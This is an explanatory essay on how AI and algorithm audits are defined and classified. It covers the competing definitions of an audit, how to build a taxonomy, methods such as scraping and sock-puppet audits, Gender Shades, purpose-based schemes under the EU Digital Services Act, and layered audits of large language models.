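# How AI audits are classified, and whether one shared taxonomy is possible

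## What an AI audit is, and what a classification of audits should do

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations, by someone separate from the people who built it. Regulators, law firms, consultancies, journalists, campaign groups and academics all do this work, but their methods differ widely. One auditor might send thousands of queries to a website and count what comes back, while another reads a company's risk policies and interviews its staff. Because both call the result an audit, a hospital or bank learns little from hearing that a system passed one. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a field scan of the people and firms that audit AI, the lack of common standards makes it hard to check claims that an AI system has been audited at all.

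A classification of audits lets people say which kind of audit took place. Several classifications already exist, and they conflict, partly because they are based on different pre-AI ideas of what an audit is.

### Three traditions behind the word

"Audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it meant an official examination of spoken accounts. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern financial audit to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Shareholders wanted a check on the managers who ran large companies with shareholders' money. For a long time auditors compared past transactions with a fixed baseline. In the 1980s they adopted risk-based auditing, which also covers how an organisation works and what might go wrong, and began to advise management as well as check it. The accounting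 scholar Michael Power, whose book *The Audit Society* Mökander draws on, called the financial audit a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort.

Safety auditing grew out of the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where workers formed unions and demanded better conditions. A safety auditor compares a business's practices with its own policies and the law. Auditors use simple tools such as checklists and interviews, and they focus largely on management and workplace culture, because most accidents with engineered systems stem from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than broken components. Mökander also notes that auditors depend on the business's cooperation for evidence, and that a box-ticking audit can create a false sense of safety.

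In the social sciences, an audit is a field experiment. The researcher randomises one characteristic of a person, sends that person (or a letter from an invented one) into a real setting, and measures what happens. Social scientists have used such audit studies since the 1950s, often to detect racial or gender discrimination. In the best-known example, from 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés, giving some white-sounding names and others Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, and the gap was much the same in every industry they studied. The discrimination was visible only in the aggregate, since a single unanswered résumé would have proved nothing.

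*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes how Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, applied this method to software. Sweeney had searched for her own name on Google and found an advertisement hinting at an arrest record she did not have. She then collected the advertisements that Google served for more than 2,000 real names and found that they were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for names likely to belong to Black people. She could not determine why. Advertisers might have targeted those names, or Google's software might have learned from users' clicks which wording earned more.

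An accountant audits with the client's agreement and hopes to reassure. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not need employers' agreement for their study, and researchers in their tradition often hope to provoke a reaction. The meaning of "audit" broadened further in computing. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that audit studies in the social sciences are experiments by definition, whereas people now also use "algorithmic audit" for purely observational studies and direct inspection of an algorithm.

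### Three definitions of an AI audit

Metaxa and colleagues stay close to the social-science tradition. They define an algorithm audit as "repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output" to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. The auditor has no direct access to the internals, and the system's owner need not consent or even know. They distinguish audits from ordinary testing. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to different users and compares their reactions, so it is studying the users. A test suite returns a pass or a fail for each case, while an audit produces a finding about the system as a whole.

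*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives a wider definition. It counts "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" that measures the target against articulated expectations and has a stated or implied aim of accountability. To be independent, the assessors need only be operationally distinct from the engineers, so a separate team inside the same company can qualify. The target must be a specific thing, ideally one in real use, though a stand-in is sometimes acceptable. For example, one audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio examined the open-source model underneath it. A hypothetical model that researchers trained for their own paper does not qualify. The expectations can be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which no group's selection rate in hiring should fall below four-fifths of the highest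 group's. The accountability requirement excludes academic work on fairness in the abstract, but it admits some work whose authors never used the word "audit".

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. It defines an audit, in general, as a systematic process in which a qualified party gathers evidence about an organisation's conduct, records, technology and claims, so that others can rely on the organisation's statements or know that it meets the applicable standards. Frontier AI auditing is narrower, because a third party must carry it out with "deep, secure access to non-public information".

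Applied to some common activities, and assuming an aim of accountability wherever one is possible, the definitions give these results:

| Activity | Metaxa and colleagues: algorithm audit | Birhane and colleagues: audit | Brundage and colleagues: frontier AI audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider sends matched queries to a live system and compares the results | Yes | Yes | No: public access only |
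| An outside body inspects a frontier developer's models, records and safety claims | No: inside access | Yes | Yes |
| A company's separate review team examines a product before launch | No: internal | Yes | No: not a third party |
| A researcher searches a public training dataset for harmful content | No: no system to query | Yes | No: public data |
| A researcher measures fairness in a model trained only for the paper | No | No | No |
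| Engineers run pass/fail tests on their own system | No | No | No |

No audit can satisfy both the left-hand and the right-hand definition, because one requires the auditor to stay outside and the other requires inside access. The traditions behind the definitions help explain the disagreement, since an experiment works better if the subject does not know about it, while an accountant needs to see the books. The disagreement is a little less stark than the table suggests, because Brundage and colleagues require access only for their special term, not for "audit" in general, and they grant that assessments from public information have value.

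Authors also disagree about whether a standard must exist before the audit starts. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based, and say that auditors typically conduct one to assess compliance with predefined standards, regulations or guidelines. Mökander likewise refers to consistency with predefined standards or norms. Bandy (2021) set no such condition in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of published algorithm audits, and looked for any empirical study of a public algorithmic system "for potential problematic behavior". Sweeney's study fits Bandy's description, but it fits the stricter definitions only if a general norm against racial discrimination counts as a predefined standard.

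*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, sets the strictest conditions. It requires independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an evaluation of system-level risks at the level of the system. Most of the literature it reviews falls short of these conditions. Over half of the documents specify no explicit auditor role, over 66% of the audits are only concepts or proposals, and the review counts more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Strict conditions are a reasonable way to decide which audits deserve trust, but a classification that started from them would exclude much of what it needs to sort. If every audit came from an independent third party with inside access, sorting audits by auditor or by access would be pointless. The wide sense of "audit", close to that of Birhane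 and colleagues, includes audits that differ in these ways.

### Evaluation, verification, assessment and assurance

Brundage and colleagues give the clearest terms for what auditors do. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation is measuring or analysing properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. Assessment is the general term for either or both, and an audit is a particular kind of assessment.

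An audit also has a target and a criterion. The target is what the auditor examines, which can be a dataset, a model, a product, an organisation or an affected community. The criterion is the law, standard, policy or threshold against which the auditor judges the target. If someone measures how often a chatbot gives false medical advice and gets 3%, that is an evaluation. The result becomes an audit finding when a person separate from the developer compares it with a criterion, such as a limit the developer has promised to respect.

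Assurance means justified confidence in a claim, and also the work of providing it. Two auditors can reach the same verdict but give very different grounds for believing it, so Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine what an AI system does or can do, from process-oriented audits, which examine how an organisation develops, governs and monitors its systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" in a narrower sense, for these two kinds of work together, and "audit" only for technology-oriented work. The paper prefers "assurance" partly for its tone, since it associates "audit" with a retrospective and punitive exercise. The same joint review of a model and its developer's governance would therefore be an audit in Mökander's terms and assurance in the paper's.

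Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the capacity of a system, and of the processes around it, to undergo a systematic and independent evaluation. They distinguish it from transparency. A developer could publish very little about a model and still hold the logs and documents an auditor would need.

### What a good taxonomy needs

A taxonomy is a set of categories with stated rules for placing things in them, but researchers often skip the rules. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) reviewed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in information systems and neighbouring fields. Thirty of the papers did not identify their method, and the reviewers judged that 24, including some of those 30, rested on little more than the author's intuition.

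Their own definition is formal. A taxonomy T consists of n dimensions D, each with at least two characteristics C:

T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Every object must have exactly one characteristic on each dimension, so the characteristics within a dimension must not overlap and must together cover every case.

Overlap between categories usually comes from dividing audits by several principles at once. For example, the list "technical audits, external audits, bias audits" mixes the method, the auditor and the subject, so a university researcher who uses statistics to look for racial bias in a bank's lending model has done all three. Using one principle at a time avoids this problem, but the categories can still have blurred edges. Birhane and colleagues sorted academic papers by type and found that some had elements of two or three categories, so they counted each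 under the best fit. Coverage is easier to achieve superficially, because an "other" category includes every remaining audit without describing any of them.

Nickerson and colleagues give a long list of conditions for deciding when a taxonomy is finished. For example, no category may stand empty, and the latest round of revision must have added nothing new. The list has one gap that matters a good deal for audits: it contains no test of whether two people, working separately, would put the same object in the same category. Raw agreement is a misleading measure of this, because people who favour one category will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for that:

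κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two readers sort 100 audit reports into "technical" and "social". Each calls 80 of them technical, and they give the same label to 80 reports. Chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Their 80% agreement is therefore less than two-fifths of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

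A taxonomy can pass all these tests and still serve little purpose. Hjørland's *Facet analysis*, an encyclopedia article on library classification, cites the logicians Parry and Hacker, who imagine sorting rocks or animals by weight in ten-gram steps. The classes are exclusive and anyone with a scale would agree on them, but they are of little use except for calculating postage. For this reason, Nickerson and colleagues want the purpose settled at the start. For example, someone classifying computers for buyers will look at memory and chips if the buyers are interested in processing power, but at the interface if they are interested in everyday use.

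They add that a useful taxonomy should be concise, robust (able to tell the objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. They admit that the first two conflict, since every added dimension separates the objects better but makes the scheme harder to keep in mind. They also admit that these five qualities are necessary but not sufficient. The only sufficient test they can offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they concede is circular. A single principle of division is unlikely to serve everyone who uses a classification of audits. An insurer wants to know how far to trust the result, a regulator wants to know whether the audit satisfies a statute, and a graduate student planning a study wants to know how the auditor got the data.

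### Trees and facets

There are two common ways to use more than one principle. One is a tree, which applies the principles in sequence. For example, a shop with cameras of ten brands, in four styles and five price bands, could divide its stock by brand, then each brand by style, then each style by price, ending with 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 separate boxes. A customer who wants a cheap compact camera of any brand has to go down ten branches to find every option. Putting price at the top would help that customer but make the search harder for someone who cares mainly about brand.

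The alternative is to treat brand, style and price as facets, meaning independent ways in which cameras differ. Each camera gets one value on each facet, and the customer can filter by any of them in any order. The shop needs 10 + 4 + 5 = 19 labels instead of 200 boxes. Adding an eleventh brand requires only one new label, compared with twenty new boxes in the tree. The definition of Nickerson and colleagues has this form, with their dimensions as the facets.

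Librarians developed the theory. S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician and librarian, objected that a scheme that lists every class in advance cannot keep up with growing knowledge. He preferred to build classes from parts as needed. Hjørland quotes a later theorist, B. C. Vickery, on the method's central rule, which is that each facet must come from a "single characteristic of division".

Sweeney's study can be described by facets. The target was Google's advertising, the auditor was an academic outsider, the access was the same as any member of the public has, and the criterion was equal treatment by race. In a tree, someone would have to decide which of these facts matters most before filing the study.

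Trees suit questions that arise only after a certain answer to an earlier one. It makes sense to ask what size of film a camera takes only if it takes film, and to ask which internal parts of a model an auditor inspected only if the auditor had access to them. When a question doesn't arise, a faceted scheme has to use a value like "not applicable", and if too many entries have that value, the facets were not independent.

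Hjørland's deeper complaint is that facet analysis relies on logical division, in which someone reasons out the categories beforehand, at the expense of methods that start from the things being classified. New subjects are not always new combinations of existing elements, and it is unclear how one scholar could check another's choice of facets. Birhane and colleagues had a similar problem when sorting audits into those of datasets and those of models, algorithms or products. They found studies of the communities around AI systems and had to add a category for them.

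## Sorting audits by how the evidence is gathered

Most classifications of algorithm audits divide them by how the auditor gets the data. The approach goes back to *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), a conference paper by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues that shares its main title with a later survey by Metaxa and colleagues. The 2014 paper proposed five designs for finding out, from outside, whether an internet platform treats people unfairly when its owner doesn't want them to know.

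### Five designs for auditing a platform

In a code audit, the researcher obtains and studies the algorithm itself. The precedent was SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines developed with IBM. Travel agents noticed that SABRE often listed an American Airlines flight first, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The company's president told Congress that this advantage was the reason for having the system. In 1984 US regulators required the owners of such systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to order flights and how they weighted each one.

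Internet companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets, so outsiders are unlikely to see one without a legal order. Publishing an algorithm also helps people who want to abuse it. Reddit made its code open but kept part of its voting system secret to block spambots. A more serious problem is that reading code may reveal little about how a system behaves, because programmers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate and the system's behaviour depends on the data it receives. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what Reddit's published ranking code did, and some of them ended up feeding it data to see what happened. A researcher who can run the code this way, rather than only read it, controls every input and can test causes directly instead of guessing.

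The objection is weaker for small, self-contained programs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a British survey of audit methods for regulators, describes a code audit of forensic DNA software. Computer scientists found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data and so could link people to a sample that did not match their DNA.

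In a noninvasive user audit, the researcher asks users about their experiences, or asks them to share their searches and results. Sandvig and colleagues admit that calling this an audit may be a stretch. The legal risk is small because the researcher doesn't access the platform. But nobody controls the inputs, so if disadvantaged users get worse search results, there could be many reasons. People also misremember, or give answers that make them look good. In some other surveys, answers about past behaviour had error rates as high as 50%. Software that records users' screens would help with memory, but not with reluctance to share information about health, income or race.

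A scraping audit uses a script to send repeated requests to a platform and save the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix this way. Scraping produces a large, exact record of outputs, but the script may break when the site changes its layout. According to Sandvig and colleagues, scraping is as weak as a user survey for inferring causes, because it involves no randomisation or manipulation.

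Researchers studying TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, scraped workers' profiles and found that workers they perceived as Black tended to rank lower in search results. But they had no data on where the workers lived. A site might reasonably favour workers who live nearby, and distance and race are correlated in a segregated city, so distance could explain some or all of the difference in rank.

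A scraping audit can still come close to an experiment if its script sends carefully matched queries. Most later classifications would count Sweeney's study of arrest-record advertisements as a scrape, but Sweeney chose the names to search for in order to compare the results.

The sock-puppet audit most closely resembles the résumé studies. The researcher writes programs that pose as users, gives them different traits and records what the platform shows each one. Because the researcher decides how the puppets differ, the design allows causal conclusions. It also works for traits that real users may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status.

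But the puppets have to be convincing. In an audit of online housing advertisements, the researchers trained each browser profile by visiting websites popular with the group it was meant to represent, and used a separate category of advertisements to check whether the training had worked. Puppets also feed false data to the platform, though a few hundred are unlikely to matter on a very large one.

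A crowdsourced audit uses people instead of programs. The researcher recruits testers, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and tells them what to do. Testers in many countries might run the same searches and save the results, which would vary the location without deception. The researcher controls the task but not the data the platform already has about each tester. Paying a large and varied group is expensive, so Sandvig and colleagues also suggest using volunteers as secret shoppers.

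They considered this design the most promising, partly for a legal reason. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. Website owners could define what they authorised, and most prohibited bots. One team member received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal, but paying a person to behave like a computer program seemed to be legal.

Sandvig later challenged the law, and in 2020 a federal court ruled that researchers who breach a site's terms to test for discrimination do not violate the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute also cites a later Supreme Court decision that supports the same reading. Companies can still threaten to sue, and many researchers could not afford to fight such a case even if they would win.

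### A sock-puppet audit in numbers

Suppose an auditor suspects that a job site shows ads for executive jobs to fewer women than men. The auditor creates 400 accounts with the same age, city and work history, and randomly makes 200 male and 200 female. All 400 visit the same pages at the same times for a week. In that week, 60 of the male accounts (30%) and 40 of the female accounts (20%) see an ad for an executive job.

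The gap is 10 percentage points. If gender made no difference, the best estimate of the shared rate would be 100/400, or 25%. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly its typical size when only chance is at work, would then be:

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043

The observed gap is about 2.3 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifty. With 20 accounts in each group and the same percentages (6 accounts against 4), the standard error would be almost 14 points, so the auditor could conclude very little from the gap. This is why Sandvig and colleagues doubted that a few research assistants could do the job by hand.

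The calculation assumes that the accounts do not affect one another. A careful auditor would also compare two groups of identical accounts to see how much the advertisements vary when nothing else does.

If the gap holds up, the auditor can conclude that the stated gender caused it but cannot tell how. As in Sweeney's study, either the advertisers or the site's software could be responsible. Other advertisers might also have outbid the recruiters for women's attention. The auditor also cannot assume that real women face the same 10-point gap, because their browsing histories differ from those of the puppets.

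### Which methods researchers have used

Bandy coded the 62 studies in *Problematic Machine Behavior* with definitions adapted from the 2014 paper. The adapted definitions omit the noninvasive user audit. Bandy excluded nine papers on how people experience or perceive algorithms because they studied human rather than machine behaviour.

Bandy's list also has a new method, the carrier puppet. Unlike an ordinary sock puppet, which only views what the platform shows it, a carrier puppet may affect real users. In one such study, researchers placed advertisements for careers in science and engineering on Facebook and other platforms. They did not target either gender, but on Facebook the advertisements reached fewer women than men.

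Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the review to the end of 2024. They counted 176 studies, all of platforms that members of the public can use directly. Their categories differ slightly from Bandy's, so the rows match only approximately:

| Method | Bandy: 62 studies | Urman and colleagues: 176 studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scraping without a simulated user profile | 30 ("direct scrape") | 87 |
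| Simulating particular users | 12 ("sock puppets") | 48 |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 | 32 |
| Using the platform's own tools, such as its advertising system | 3 ("carrier puppet") | 10 |
| Code audit | 4 | 1 |
| Experiment by the platform itself | No such category | 3 |

Bandy's column adds up to 65 because three studies used two methods. The larger review has 50% more studies that simulate users than crowdsourced ones, although Sandvig and colleagues had expected sock puppets to be practical in few important cases. Code audits have remained rare, as they predicted. The only one in the larger review examined news apps whose code was public.

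Urman and colleagues also changed the line between scraping and sock puppets. Modern websites are so complex that researchers often automate a whole browser just to collect a page, so readers can no longer tell much about a study's design from whether it used a "puppet". Urman and colleagues instead classify studies by whether the researcher imitated a user with particular characteristics, which is a more useful distinction for anyone studying personalisation.

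Their new category for experiments by platforms is harder to defend, because it is the only one defined by who did the audit rather than how. Bandy had no such category and classified an experiment on LinkedIn's talent search, which included A/B tests on the live service, as a code audit.

Two people coded all the studies in the larger review and agreed on the data collection method 96% of the time. If both used the categories in about the proportions in the table, they would have agreed about 34% of the time by chance, which puts Cohen's kappa at roughly 0.94. By this measure, the data collection method is an unusually good basis for classifying audits.

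But reliable categories can still be uninformative. Bandy's "direct scrape" covers any data that researchers collect through "an API or other systematic query". (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data from another.) Almost half of the 62 studies fall into this category, including an analysis of Google's results for a single search phrase, the TaskRabbit study, and two studies of software that predicts reoffending in Minnesota.

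### How later lists changed the scheme

The Ada Lovelace Institute lists six methods. It keeps the original five, but reduces the noninvasive user audit to a survey. The sixth is the API audit, which Sandvig and colleagues had counted as scraping.

The split between scraping and API audits makes sense for regulators, its intended readers. A scraper collects what the website displays, while an API returns what the company chooses to provide, which may not match what users see. A regulator with the right powers could order a company to build an API that reaches internal systems, and then learn more than it could from any scraper.

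The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) has seven methods. Eticas, which carries out audits itself, wanted a list that also worked for systems without ordinary users, such as the risk scores that police use. Some of its names have new meanings, as this comparison shows:

| What the auditor does | Sandvig and colleagues (2014) | Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) | Eticas Foundation (2023) |
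| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studies the code | Code audit | Code audit | Open-source code audit |
| Asks users about their experiences | Noninvasive user audit | User survey | Ethnographic audit |
| Records what users see during normal use | Noninvasive user audit | Crowd-sourced audit | Crowdsourcing |
| Gives human testers set tasks | Crowdsourced audit | Crowd-sourced audit | Experimental user audit |
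| Collects web pages with a script | Scraping audit | Scraping audit | Scraping |
| Sends requests through an API | Scraping audit | API audit | No separate method |
| Runs programs that pose as users | Sock-puppet audit | Sock-puppet audit | Sock puppet |
| Compares predictions with real events or a benchmark | No separate method | No separate method | Comparative output audit |

The meaning of "crowdsourcing" has changed the most. In 2014 it meant having testers follow a researcher's instructions. Eticas Foundation uses the word only for recording people's normal activity, and has a different name for audits in which testers follow instructions. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses "crowdsourcing" for both.

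One of the Institute's examples is The Markup's Citizen Browser project. The news organisation paid over 2,000 Americans to install a browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Participants used the sites as they normally would, so under the 2014 scheme the project was a noninvasive user audit with automatic recording.

Whether an auditor controls the inputs affects what they can conclude. Testers with set tasks can all run the same search, but Citizen Browser's participants had different friends and habits, so The Markup warned readers not to treat differences between groups as proof that Facebook had targeted those groups. The label "crowdsourced" alone doesn't show whether anyone controlled the inputs.

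The comparative output audit fits the list less well than the others. The auditor compares a system's predictions with what happened, or its performance with that of another system or a benchmark. Eticas did this for VioGén, which the Spanish authorities use to estimate the danger to victims of gender-based violence. Eticas could not obtain the system's database, so it used a public record of homicide victims. "Comparative output" describes what Eticas did with those data, but none of the three lists has a category for gathering evidence from public records.

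### Gender Shades

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is one of the best-known AI audits, but it is hard to place in the 2014 scheme. Gender Shades tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type, with a dermatologist advising on the skin-type labels. They sent the photographs to each company's API and compared the guesses with the gender labels.

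The companies' systems did worse on women than on men and worse on darker skin than on lighter skin, and the gaps were larger when gender and skin tone were combined. Bandy gives error rates for Face++ of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. An auditor who averaged over all the faces would have missed these gaps.

Gender Shades does not fit neatly into any of the categories that Sandvig and colleagues proposed. Buolamwini and Gebru did not see any code, question users, create fake accounts or recruit testers. The remaining category, scraping, does include API requests, but Sandvig and colleagues described it as a way to collect what a platform already displays, with no manipulation, whereas Gender Shades depended on a carefully chosen set of inputs.

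The audit was not a full experiment either, because nobody can randomly assign a skin tone to a face, and two sets of photographs may also differ in lighting or pose. It could show that the software failed one group far more often, but not exactly which features of the images caused the failures. One likely cause is that the data used to train such systems included too few darker-skinned women.

Later authors have placed the study, or work like it, in different categories. Bandy codes it as a direct scrape, and the Ada Lovelace Institute uses it as its example of an API audit. It also meets Eticas's definition of a comparative output audit, a method Eticas considers suitable for facial recognition. But Eticas recommends an experimental user audit with live participants for testing facial recognition on people with disabilities. The question would be much the same as in Gender Shades, but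 the category changes because the test uses volunteers instead of a set of photographs.

A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. All the companies in the original audit had released new versions with smaller gaps between groups. Systems from companies outside the first audit, including Amazon and Kairos, also performed unevenly. Bandy codes this follow-up as a carrier-puppet study, although it again measured how commercial systems classified faces from different groups. If a study and its repetition can fall into different categories, the categories probably suit this kind of audit poorly. The 2014 designs assume that a researcher is trying to observe what passes between a platform and its users, but a benchmark test like Gender Shades has no users to observe or imitate.

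### Sorting by purpose instead

In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) challenge the approach itself. They argue that sorting audits by data collection made sense when outsiders had few ways to get data. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, has changed that.

The Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest services, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission was still drafting the detailed rules for this access when Panigutti and colleagues wrote. Platforms must also submit the reasons for their content-moderation decisions to a public database, and the largest services must publish a searchable record of their advertisements. The independent auditors who check each year whether these services comply with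 the Act also get access to internal systems.

They built their scheme around the Act, starting from its list of risks, which includes illegal content and harm to elections, children and mental health. They then gathered 300 studies by searching two academic databases and following up references, including some to journalism. After screening the abstracts, they chose 40 for full review and added others that these cited. They discussed borderline cases until they agreed, then sorted the studies into four types by purpose.

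A risk-uncovering study looks for harms that nobody has identified yet. It often starts with a chance observation by a user or a journalist. *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, used automated accounts to investigate whether TikTok was leading teenagers into streams of harmful videos.

A reverse-engineering study tries to work out how a system responds to its inputs. In one such study, researchers ran pairs of TikTok accounts that differed in only one respect, such as language, location or which videos they liked. They found that following another account had the strongest influence on what TikTok recommended.

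Interface design studies examine how a service's layout influences its users and, through them, its algorithms. Researchers who analyzed YouTube's comment section noted that downvotes did not reduce a comment's upvote count and that the comments with the most engagement appeared at the top. They concluded that this design rewarded provocation.

A risk-measuring study estimates how much an algorithm contributes to a known risk. One team scraped YouTube comments to test whether moderators treated left-wing and right-wing videos differently. After accounting for factors such as hate speech and false content, the researchers found no political bias. Another team used automated accounts with different viewing histories to measure how often YouTube suggested videos containing misinformation.

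Automated accounts appear in three of these four types, and the two YouTube studies that measured risks collected their data in different ways. Purpose and data collection are therefore separate facets, because a reader cannot infer one from the other.

Panigutti and colleagues discuss data collection separately from their four types. They list six familiar methods (APIs, scraping, crowdsourcing, surveys and interviews, sock puppets, and carrier puppets) and expect researchers to combine them with any of the four types. The list omits code audits because it covers methods for researchers without internal access.

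Purposes are harder to separate than methods. The "interface design" category describes what is studied, and a researcher could study an interface either to uncover a risk or to measure one. A single study can also have several purposes. Sweeney's, for example, began by chance, as risk-uncovering studies often do, and went on to measure the risk, though Bandy needed only one label for its method. Panigutti and colleagues do not report how often two people working separately would assign the same purpose to a study, so there is no figure to compare with the 96% agreement on methods.

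Classifying audits by purpose works better when new sources of data appear. A researcher who studies moderation decisions in the EU's public database is not scraping a platform, posing as a user or reading code, so a list of collection methods needs a new entry for this work. Under a classification by purpose, it could easily fit among studies that measure risk.

Even so, anyone judging the result would need to know where the data came from, because companies decide what their APIs return and write the explanations that go into the moderation database. Scrapers and sock puppets collect data on less of the system, but that data does not depend on what the company reports about itself.

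## Sorting audits by what is examined, and when

Audits can be sorted by target, which is the thing they examine. For example, one auditor might send a thousand prompts to a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Another might send the same prompts to a hospital chatbot built on that model. Both collect evidence in the same way, but the chatbot audit matters to one hospital's patients, while the model audit matters to every company that uses the model. The widest target is an ecosystem, meaning the communities and institutions that an AI system affects or depends on.

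### What academic auditors examine

Birhane and colleagues sorted 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 by target. According to their breakdown by source, they found 232 by reading through the proceedings of smaller computing conferences where audits often appear. They found the other 109 by searching two large digital libraries for titles with "audit", "accountability", "case study", "bias", "fairness" or "assurance". When a term returned more than 500 papers in the larger library, they checked only the 500 that the search engine ranked most relevant.

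The sorting began with three classes: audits of products, models or algorithms; audits of data; and "meta-commentary", which covers critiques of auditing and proposals for new methods. The ecosystem class was added during the sorting. For one study in this class, researchers held workshops on child welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families. Each study is counted only under the class that fits it best, so the totals understate how many studies dealt with each target.

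The class sizes follow from the survey's tables of word counts. For example, 69 abstracts in the first class mention bias, or 32.5% of the class, so the class has 212 studies. Calculating the other class sizes the same way brings the total to 337, the number of studies with an abstract.

| Class | Studies | Abstracts that mention interviews, workshops or other qualitative methods | Abstracts that mention benchmarks | Abstracts that mention accountability |
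| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product, model or algorithm | 212 | 13 (6%) | 6 (3%) | 29 (14%) |
| Data | 46 | 3 (7%) | 14 (30%) | 4 (9%) |
| Ecosystem | 15 | 6 (40%) | 0 | 5 (33%) |
| Meta-commentary | 64 | 4 (6%) | 4 (6%) | 18 (28%) |

An audit's target affects its method. Data auditors might count the pornographic images in a dataset, or remove part of the data and measure what changes. Ecosystem auditors are far more likely to talk to people. Abstracts are an imperfect guide to methods, and adding or removing one study would change the ecosystem percentages by almost seven points, but the gap between 40% and 6% is much larger than that.

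Only 15 of the 273 studies that examined something other than auditing itself were ecosystem audits. The true share may be higher, because the survey left out economics and sociology journals, where researchers might be more likely to publish such work.

The first class is very broad. It includes studies of YouTube's comment moderation, models that the US tax authority uses for tax audits, and the language model GPT-3. Birhane and colleagues group these studies because their methods are similar, so the class depends partly on method, although the classification is supposed to be by target. They also have no academic class for organisations, which are a common target elsewhere. For instance, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office reads documents, runs tests and interviews key staff to audit how companies and public bodies handle personal data.

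The survey gives examples of each class's impact but no counts. Some data audits led to the withdrawal of datasets, including 80 Million Tiny Images after an academic audit and Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces after a *Financial Times* investigation. Gender Shades, a product audit, led companies to improve their software. Ecosystem audits more often led to demands for new laws or policies, for example on police use of facial recognition.

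Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits have more impact when they name a specific target and say what should change. Their counterexample is the consulting firm ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. Critics found the audit too general to support any particular demand. But HireVue had also commissioned the audit and defined its scope, so a lack of independence could explain the weak result just as well.

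### Three layers for large language models

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, separate the model from the products built on it. Typically one company trains a language model and many others adapt it. An auditor who sees only the model can't know how a hospital will use it, while an auditor who sees only the hospital's chatbot can do little about faults in the original training data. They therefore propose audits at three levels:

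| Layer | What the auditor examines | When | What the audit passes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance audit | The company that develops the model | Before the model is adapted for particular uses | Records of how the company built the model, and its intended and prohibited uses |
| Model audit | The model's abilities and limits | After initial training, before release | A report on the limits, for the developer and for companies that build on the model |
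| Application audit | A product that uses the model | Before launch and continuously afterwards | Logs of the product's effects, for redesigning the model and updating its documentation |

A governance audit examines a company's processes. The auditor reviews its management structures, gathers documents that trace how the model was developed, and maps who is responsible for what.

Mökander and colleagues recommend that model audits assess properties that are socially relevant, carry over predictably to later products and are measurable with existing tools. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected prompts, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract private training data. An auditor could measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas. A model with a high score might still be unreliable in a specialised field, so someone has to check again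 at the next level.

An application audit has two parts. A functionality audit checks whether the product's purpose is lawful, ethical and consistent with the uses the model's developer intended. An impact audit assesses the product's effects on users, social groups and the environment, regardless of its purpose.

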